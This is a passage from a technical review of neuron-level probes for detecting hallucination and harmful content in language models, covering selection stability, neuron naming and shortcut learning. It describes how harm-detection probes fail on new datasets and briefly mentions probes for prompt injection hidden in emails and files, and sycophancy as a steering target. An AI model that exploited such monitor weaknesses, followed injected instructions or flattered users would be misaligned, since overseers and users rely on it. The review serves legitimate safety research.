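A detailed test of this problem in language models concerns hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) rather than harm. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict when it will hallucinate. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with a modified procedure and asked whether those neurons were special.

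Cavus and colleagues used two related models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, and 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). Each model answered every question ten times. They labeled a question "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how much each of the 348,160 feedforward units contributed to its layer's output and trained an L1 probe on the results. The probes kept between two and nine neurons. Their AUROC ranged from 0.61 on NQ-Open to 0.97 on BioASQ, so a few neurons could predict hallucination, sometimes very well.

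The study proposes five diagnostics for such claims. Two use Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons that two selections share divided by the number in either.

| Diagnostic | What it compares | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Feature correlation | Each selected neuron with all the unselected ones | More than about 30% have a partner correlated above 0.7 |
| Bootstrap stability | Selections from at least five resampled training sets | Mean Jaccard overlap below 0.7 |
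| L1 against L2 | The selected neurons with the top-ranked neurons under a squared (L2) penalty | Overlap below 50% |
| Control intervention | Changing the selected neurons with changing random neurons in the same layers | No numerical cutoff |
| Datasets and models | Selections made separately on each | Mean Jaccard overlap at or near zero |

Cavus and colleagues describe the cutoffs as empirical guidelines. They applied the first three diagnostics to Gemma. For TriviaQA, they used a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

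| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a partner correlated above 0.7. Such partners may be common in a set of 348,160 neurons, so it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have one. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of a neuron's variance unexplained, so not every partner could serve as a replacement.

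The bootstrap result is the most direct evidence about retraining. A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original training set, drawn at random with repeats allowed. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means that they share six or seven. That is far above chance, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share even one. But retraining on a resampled version of the same data still replaces three or four of the ten neurons.

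The low agreement between the L1 and L2 probes is weak evidence that a second training run would select different neurons. L2's squared penalty spreads weight across similar neurons, so if ten near-copies share a total weight of 0.8, each gets 0.08 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.2. The two probes would therefore disagree even if the L1 probe picked the same copy in every run. Their disagreement mainly shows that similar neurons exist, which the first diagnostic had already shown.

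Across datasets, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection and MedGemma's BioASQ selection shared three. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurred across datasets and models, and Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for further experiments.

### How much of the suppression effect is specific?

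The control intervention tested whether the selected neurons matter to the model's answers. On TriviaQA, setting Gemma's nine selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, from 0.496 to 0.472. Setting nine random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it by 1.4 points, to 0.482. Only about 1.0 point, roughly two-fifths of the effect, is therefore specific to the selected neurons, which amounts to five answers on the 500 questions used in each run.

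Cavus and colleagues conclude that random neurons do not reproduce the effect, and they report a p-value below 0.001. But their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with the random control, so it does not show that the remaining 1.0 point is more than noise. The other experiment, on BioASQ, gives further reason for doubt. Suppressing MedGemma's selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while the random control raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large.

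It is also unclear why accuracy fell, since suppressing these neurons should have raised it if they caused hallucinations. The model may have refused more often, and the study counts refusals as wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether suppression damaged the model's general abilities. Their detection results are solid, but the evidence that these particular neurons control hallucination is weak.

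### What is known about harm probes

There is much less evidence of this kind for harm probes. Jiao and colleagues checked SIREN's stability by widening the range of penalty strengths they searched, and the final F1 score changed by less than 0.1 points. They argue that combining layers dilutes any instability in the layer probes. That argument is reasonable for detection, but F1 can stay the same while the selected neurons change, so the check does not show whether retraining would select the same neurons.

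Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for *NeST*, a method that makes models safer by adjusting only the neurons most associated with harmful prompts. They trained a linear probe on each layer's feedforward units and kept the neurons with unusually large positive weights. They then repeated the selection for ten models, first with different random seeds and then with a different set of harmful prompts.

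| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 76.8% | 63.3–90.5% |
| Harmful prompts | 90.2% | 83.9–94.9% |

These figures are higher than those for hallucination neurons. An overlap of 76.8% means that two selections of equal size share about 87% of their neurons. In nine of the ten models, a new seed changed the selection more than new harmful prompts did, even though a seed carries no information about harm. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to redundant neurons and neurons close to the cutoff. That is plausible, and it is the problem Zou and Hastie described, but milder, probably because this probe does not use an L1 penalty to choose neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues also did not resample the training texts, so the figures cannot replace a bootstrap test of an L1 harm probe.

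Sparse L1 selection can be more stable than the hallucination study suggests. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) report overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76, although they chose the penalty strength and sample size to maximize overlap.

*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense against prompts that trick models into harmful answers, raises a related objection to choosing harm neurons by probe weight. It argues that the weights are not identifiable when neurons far outnumber training texts. With 400 prompts and thousands of neurons in a layer, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same scores on all 400. The penalty then determines which set the developer gets, so a different penalty would give different weights.

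### Two probes, two reasons

Suppose a team trains two probes on different samples. The first gives neuron A a weight of 0.8 and neuron B a weight of zero, and the second does the reverse. Both neurons have an activation of 3 on the message threatening to burn down a neighbor's house. The neuron with the nonzero weight adds 2.4 to each probe's score, and both probes flag the message, but the explanation is neuron A for the first probe and neuron B for the second. The explanations could differ in this way even if the two probes were equally accurate on every benchmark.

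If a second training run selects different neurons, each explanation is still faithful to its own probe. But the difference undermines the claim that the language model itself recognizes threats using one run's neurons rather than the other's.

Retraining the probe may also change the reason given to a user who appeals, even though the message, the rule and the flag are the same. If A contributed to 30% of flags one month and 5% the next, the drop may come from a change in the probe rather than in what users wrote. And if an engineer removes A because it also responds to sports reports, the next probe may use B, which has the same fault.

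### When the group is the signal

A defender of sparse probes can reply that the choice between A and B does not matter. If the two neurons are identical, their weights add up to 0.8 in every equally good probe, however the weight is split. Their combined contribution is therefore also the same, so an explanation that named the pair would be stable.

Standard measures of stability can miss that two runs selected different features carrying nearly the same information. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes two pairs of features, one pair correlated at 0.974 and the other at 0.994. If one run selected the first member of each pair and another run selected the second, their Jaccard overlap would be zero, even though both runs had found almost the same information.

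Some evidence suggests that groups of features are more stable than their individual members. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method for changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The method builds the vector from connected features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary. For toxicity, two samples of training examples gave sets of connections with a Jaccard overlap of 0.77, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The gap was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with an overlap of 0.58 and a similarity of 0.97.

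The hallucination study supports the same conclusion. The NQ-Open probe shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. It ranked the answers well, but its cutoff did not work on BioASQ, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was only 0.54.

An unstable list of neurons can come from a real signal, but the group of neurons carrying that signal may be too large to name. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false medical answers in four models. Neurons chosen for their individual accuracy beat random ones mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50, and by about 300 the two performed alike. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.769 for the whole layer. If almost any few hundred neurons will do, the group is much of the layer,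 and a reviewer can't learn from it why content was flagged.

Neurons in the same group may also behave differently on unusual texts. A and B could correlate at 0.95 on the training data because most threats use similar words, but respond differently to a threat written as a poem. Appeals are likely to include many borderline and unusual messages, so a team should check that the neurons it treats as interchangeable also behave alike on those messages.

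### Ways to get a steadier list

Zou and Hastie's own remedy, the elastic net, adds the two penalties together:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2.$$

The first term still sets many weights to zero, and the second spreads weight across similar neurons. For linear regression with standardized variables, Zou and Hastie prove that if two variables have a correlation of $\rho$ and weights of the same sign, their weights differ by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$. The square root is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 but 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7, so the guarantee is strong for nearly identical neurons but weak for many of the partners that Cavus and colleagues counted. The list of neurons is also longer, and a reviewer could mistake the top five for separate pieces of evidence when they might all be copies of one signal.

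Stability selection repeats the fit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the neurons that are selected often. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) combined it with an elastic net to find neurons associated with invented references in Qwen2.5-32B. They ran 20 fits, each on half the data, and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 of 1,769,472 neurons, depending on whether the error was in the title, authors, year, venue or identifier. No neuron passed when they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure. This check takes little compute and is convincing evidence that the selected neurons don't reflect pure noise.

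However, stability selection with a plain L1 penalty can discard the strongest signal. If two similar neurons, A and B, each appear in half the fits, both miss a 60% cutoff, even though every fit includes one or the other. *Cluster Stability Selection* calls this vote splitting, and counts votes for groups of similar features to avoid it. To use this method, the developer has to decide in advance which neurons belong together.

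Another option is to test each neuron on its own. Zhao and colleagues compare each neuron's average activation on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, then apply a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected neurons that are false positives. Each neuron passes or fails separately, so selecting one doesn't exclude its near-copies. But they note that almost every neuron differs between the two sets of prompts, so the test excludes few of them. A later step excludes most of the rest by ranking neurons by AUROC and keeping a fixed number. Testing neurons one at a time also cannot find suppressor variables, which are useful only in combination with others.

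Knockoff tests control false discoveries while considering all the features together. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The procedure first creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but the procedure generates them without using the labels, so they carry no information about the labels beyond what the real features already contain. An L1 probe then trains on the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature gets the score

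$$W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde{w}_j|,$$

where $\tilde{w}_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of features scoring below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones score above $t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

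where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the developer will accept.

Enkhbayar tested 512 features of the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with $q$ set to 0.1. The method selected 129 features for predicting whether a review was positive, at a threshold of 0.158. For the ratio to stay below 0.1, at most 11 features can have scored below −0.158. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so these results do not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no relevant signal.

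The guarantee also depends on conditions that a harm probe may not meet. This version needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which could have removed rare but important ones. This version also approximates the features' distribution with a Gaussian, which is a poor fit for features that are zero on most texts. One of the top ten features was active on only 5% of texts. A Gaussian might fit residual coordinates better.

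Near-copies are still a problem for knockoff tests, which check whether a neuron adds information once all the others are known. If neurons A and B are identical, neither adds any, so the test would have no grounds for selecting either, however well the pair detects threats. To get a stable and useful answer, a team would have to group such neurons first and test each group as a whole.

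## Do the selected neurons stand for concepts a person can name?

Even if every training run selected the same neurons, a reviewer would learn little from reading that neuron 1,204 in layer 9 raised the score. Someone has to name the concept the neuron stands for, such as "threats of violence", and that name can be wrong even when the neuron's contribution to the score is exact.

### Three concepts in two neurons

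A neuron is easiest to name when it is monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several, and the leading explanation is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons, and these patterns overlap.

Suppose two feedforward units carry three concepts. The last column gives the score of a probe with weights of 1 and −1.

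| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Military history | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Neuron 1 is active for threats and military history, and neuron 2 for recipes and military history, so neither can be named after a single concept. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe still flags only the threat. But two activations aren't always enough to determine the amounts of three concepts. Activations of 0.8 and 0.6 could come from military history alone or from a text that mixes a threat (0.8) with some cooking (0.6). A threat to poison someone's dinner might activate both neurons at 1, giving a score of 0, so the probe would miss it.

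Such confusions do a model little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more concepts than neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

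Gurnee and colleagues would expect the residual stream's coordinates to be polysemantic even if the model had no more concepts than dimensions, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs while the other units took their average values. The sets of feedforward units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the feedforward block's output, which also has no privileged basis. This result favors feedforward units over the residual coordinates that SIREN probably reads, though needing fewer units doesn't mean that a person can name what each one stands for.

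### What single neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues introduced k-sparse probing, which limits a probe to $k$ neurons and varies $k$. They started with 256 neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe on them alone, and repeated this until one was left. If the probe still works at $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. They did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

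Some single neurons closely matched a concept a person can name. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost only on French text, on Go code, or on US patent documents. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only inside Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero made the smallest model 8% worse at predicting French text and barely affected its predictions on other text. The same kind of change in the largest model made only a 0.2% difference.

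In the early layers, by contrast, the probes found many neurons that almost perfectly separated one of 21 compound words, such as "social security", from phrases containing only one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three such neurons had no clear meaning individually, but their sum did, and it separated "social security" from every other word combination in the sample. Each neuron responded to a different set of unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activated all three strongly.

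A moderation team that displays a probe's top neurons one by one could have this problem. It could show three neurons that together detect threats, but name each one after whatever else activates it.

Even when a neuron seems to stand for a single concept, that is hard to prove. Gurnee and colleagues write that "conclusive statements about monosemanticity remain methodologically out of reach". To prove that a neuron means "French", a researcher would have to decide what counts as French and search billions of tokens for exceptions. Rare exceptions are the hardest to rule out because random samples seldom contain any. The French neuron they studied also responded to French names in English text, and many of their code neurons did not activate inside code comments.

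A neuron can score well on a test despite such exceptions. One of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the other tokens were from section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to affect the score. The same could easily happen with a neuron that seems to detect harm. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of threats and 1% of other texts. If half of the test set is threats, about 99% of the texts that activate the neuron will be threats. On a service where one message in 1,000 is a threat, only about 8% of the messages that activate it will be threats.

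### How well single neurons detect toxicity

In *Redefining Experts*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues tested neurons directly on toxic language. They used Jigsaw, a set of English Wikipedia comments, and ToxiCN, a set of Chinese social media posts, with four language models for each. They scored each neuron by how well its highest activation in a text predicted the toxicity label, measured by AUROC. For comparison, they sorted each layer's activations into two clusters without using the labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the labels.

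| Dataset | Single neurons, mean AUROC | Whole layers, mean AUROC | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 54.66% | 63.32% | 8.66 points | 15.84% |
| ToxiCN | 56.89% | 60.97% | 4.08 points | 7.17% |

The paper describes the Jigsaw result as an improvement of 15.84 percentage points, but 15.84% is the relative gain. BERT's reported single-neuron average of 54.37% cannot cover all neurons, because only 11.13% of them scored above 0.50 and only 3.68% above 0.55. The average presumably covers only neurons that had already passed some cutoff, so a typical neuron did worse.

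Shaik and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are unreliable indicators of toxicity, which seems right for most neurons. But they treat an AUROC below 0.5 as a failure, even though a neuron at 0.35 is as informative as one at 0.65. The neuron at 0.35 is less active on toxic texts, so a probe would give it a negative weight. Text length may also have affected the scores, since every neuron has more chances to reach a high maximum in a longer comment.

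A probe can detect well even if each of its neurons is weak. If 100 neurons each have an AUROC of 0.55, and their activations are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their sum has an AUROC of about 0.90. Real neurons overlap in what they measure, so the gain would be smaller. The whole-layer figures do not show how much smaller, because they come from clustering without labels, and a probe trained on the same activations should do considerably better. The study is therefore not evidence that sparse probes are poor detectors.

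It is evidence against giving one neuron as the reason for a flag. In the example with 100 neurons, each accounts for about a hundredth of the difference between toxic and harmless texts. The top neuron on a given text might account for a little more, but an explanation that named only that neuron would leave out nearly everything that produced the flag.

A neuron may also have a low AUROC because it detects something narrower than toxicity that a person could still name. "Toxic" covers insults, threats, obscenity and more. Suppose a neuron is active on every threat and on nothing else, and 5% of toxic comments are threats. It ranks those comments above all harmless ones but ties on the other 95%, so its AUROC for toxicity is only 0.525, although "threats" would be a perfect name for it. Gurnee and colleagues note that when one neuron detects a feature badly but several together detect it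 well, the model may be using superposition, or the feature may be a union of narrower features that each have a neuron. A researcher can tell these apart by checking which neurons are active together, since a text that contains only a threat would activate only the threat neuron in a union but several neurons in superposition. Running a test like that of Shaik and colleagues separately for each kind of toxicity would show whether some of the weak neurons are good detectors of something narrower.

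### How neurons get their names

The usual way to name a neuron is to run many texts through the model, collect the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short description from the top texts, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

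In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the test texts that activated them fitted. The neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

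The second figure matters more to a reviewer, who starts from an active neuron and wants to know whether its name applies. That figure depends partly on how many texts of each kind Huang and colleagues included. They also counted any activation above zero, however weak. A weak activation on a single token hardly affects a probe's score, but a detector like SIREN averages over the whole text, so many weak activations can add up.

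GPT-4's scores did not reveal these errors. Across the 300 neurons, the scores correlated at about −0.1 with the audit's F1. Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that responds to "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Its score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will mention it, so the mistake would almost never lower the score.

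### When the same neuron gets three names

Top-activating texts can mislead people as well as models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons, or coordinates, of BERT's final layer. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who looked at only one source could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

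This was not unique to neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text sources. The result for random directions is more damaging, because nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of 768 coordinates to stand for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster of sentences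 lies at the far end in each. Being able to name a neuron is therefore very weak evidence that it stands for anything.

The neurons did carry some meaning, however. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common tokens, the token became steadily more or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four sources. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. But the tokens that most often behaved this way were words like "can", "is" and "are", which would not help a moderator.

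The texts used to train a harm probe are a poor choice for naming its neurons, because in a collection of abusive messages, the top-scoring texts along many directions will be some kind of abuse. A team should also look at each neuron's top texts in news, fiction and ordinary chat, and repeat the exercise with random directions. If the random directions get equally convincing names, the names are weak evidence of what the neurons represent.

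Reading only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly also misses the text that activates it less. For one neuron in an early layer of the smallest Pythia model, someone who read only the top 20 texts from a sample of 10 billion tokens would have missed almost all the phrases it responds to. Sixteen of those 20 texts showed the letters "he" inside German words beginning with "Schönhe".

To account for neurons that respond to several concepts, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each neuron several descriptions. The method samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. The best of a neuron's five descriptions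 reached an average AUROC of 0.85 at picking out texts that activate it. The average over all five was only 0.65, the same as the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons, so some of the descriptions are informative but many are not. *NeuronScope* (2026) also revises each description after checking it against the neuron's activations.

A neuron that responds to several things can still stand for one concept. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, such as a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which can all be called "cutlery". They admit that the distinction is subjective. A neuron that responds to threats, slurs and insults could reasonably be called "abuse", but that name, though accurate, might be too vague for a reviewer who has to decide which rule applies.

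### How much data a name needs

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a model that matches a human concept, and naming searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron. The match on a sample of texts can be better than the true match, just as a model can do better on its training data than on new data. If the measure of the match is AUROC, there are $M$ candidate names, and every concept appears in a share $c$ of $n$ texts, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error for every candidate is at most

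$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2\,c\,(1-c)\,n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate names and 95% confidence, about 8,500 texts are enough to keep the error below 0.05 for concepts that appear in half the texts. Concepts that appear in one text in 1,000 require about 2.1 million. These are worst-case bounds, so fewer texts may be enough in practice, but many of the concepts a moderator cares about are rare in ordinary text. Adding harmful messages to the sample would raise $c$, but it would also introduce the distortion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

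Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a neuron's name is. They resample the texts 100 times, name the neuron each time, and report the smallest set of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. A larger set means a less stable name. If a neuron is named "threats" in 96 runs, the set contains only that name, but another neuron might need six names to reach 95 runs. A moderation tool could display the whole set instead of a single name.

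The first guarantee holds only if the sample comes from the same source as the texts on which people will use the name, so it doesn't cover a case like neuron 221. It also ensures only that the chosen name is nearly the best on the list. If the list has "threats" and "recipes" but not "imperative sentences", a neuron for imperatives will get a wrong name, perhaps very consistently. The second guarantee, for the set of names, holds only if the right name is on the list and beats the others by a clear margin, which it may not do for a polysemantic neuron. The experiments on real networks used image models. In them, Yan and colleagues found that one naming method gave much more consistent results than another on the same neurons.

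### From flag to neuron, and from neuron to name

Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model that attributes a finding of pneumonia to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", when the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. The neuron may have produced the finding, but the doctor still gets a false reason for it.

The explanation for a flag on the message about burning down a neighbor's house could be wrong in the same way. To tell a reviewer "flagged because of a threat", a team needs to show that the neuron's contribution carried the score past the cutoff and that the threat activated the neuron in this message. With a linear probe, the team can check the first condition by arithmetic, but the second could still be false, for instance if the neuron responded to the word "tonight". In SIREN, a neuron could match its name perfectly and yet have little effect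 on the final network's score for this message. If the first condition held for 90% of flags and the second for 60%, and the failures were unrelated, only 54% of the reasons shown to reviewers would be correct.

Rerunning the detector with the neuron at its baseline tests the first link. To test the second, a team can change the threat to burn down the neighbor's house tonight into a plan to paint it, and check whether the neuron's activation falls. The team should also try a threat in entirely different words, because the activation would also fall if the neuron responded only to "burn", and "threats" would then be the wrong label.

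## Does the probe detect harm, or wording that accompanies harm in its training data?

A probe can flag content for a bad reason even if every selected neuron is labeled accurately. Training favors any neuron that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and the property that best separates them may not be harm.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on harmful texts that are nearly all requests for instructions and harmless texts that are nearly all trivia questions. Neuron 1 responds to requests for instructions and is active on 98% of the harmful texts and 3% of the harmless ones. Neuron 2 responds to danger and is active on 80% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones. Each neuron has an activation of 1 when active. The probe gives neuron 1 a weight of 3 and neuron 2 a weight of 1, has a bias of −2, and flags any text that scores above zero.

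| Text | Contribution of neuron 1 | Contribution of neuron 2 | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | +3 | +1 | 2 | Yes |
| How to bake bread | +3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Threat to burn down a neighbor's house | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |

This probe flags every request for instructions and nothing else. On a balanced test set from the same sources, it would still classify 97.5% of examples correctly.

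A property that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut. New test texts from the same sources cannot reveal a shortcut, because they contain it too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) give an example in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, which studies probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails or files a model reads. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without using the model.

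### Control tasks

A probe may also be accurate because it has memorized its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word is assigned a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

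Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. SIREN's final classifier is also a small neural network. According to Barez and colleagues, low selectivity means we cannot tell whether a probe learned the task itself or found the information in the model's representations.

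One objection to control tasks is that their results may not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe and not from the representation.

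A more serious limitation for harm detection is that a probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a shortcut. The probe in our example has learned a real regularity in its training data without memorizing anything, so it would fail on random labels.

A control task can reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut also works on the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls,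 by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC depending on the model.

The equivalent control for a harm probe would be to shuffle the labels among texts from the same dataset. But if every dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, shuffling leaves every label the same, so the control probe is identical to the real one. Such data cannot show whether a probe has learned to recognize harm or datasets.

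### "Make a bomb" and "make a bread"

The best-known criticism of harm probes, *False Sense of Security* (2025), used data of this kind. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last-layer residual stream of seven models, at the prompt's last token. Each classifier learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, and accuracy was above 98% on new texts from the same two datasets.

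They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training texts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Of the test datasets, Dolly contains only harmless texts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests. The table gives accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training texts | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
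|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

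When Wang and colleagues instead asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether each prompt was harmful, it correctly identified 99.8% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful. The probe's flag can therefore differ greatly from the model's own judgment of harm on the same text.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, on texts from the training datasets. Words and short phrases alone were therefore nearly enough to separate the datasets, but the probes may not have relied on them.

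The next experiment tests the probes themselves on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The paper's text describes a collapse in accuracy on these rewrites, but a table caption says that accuracy remained high. Because the rewrites are harmless, accuracy is the share of them that the probe did not flag. An accuracy of 24.4% for Gemma-3-4b on the AdvBench rewrites means that the probe still flagged 75.6% of them.

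Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Rewrites judged harmless | Paraphrased rewrites judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 24.5% | 90.5% |
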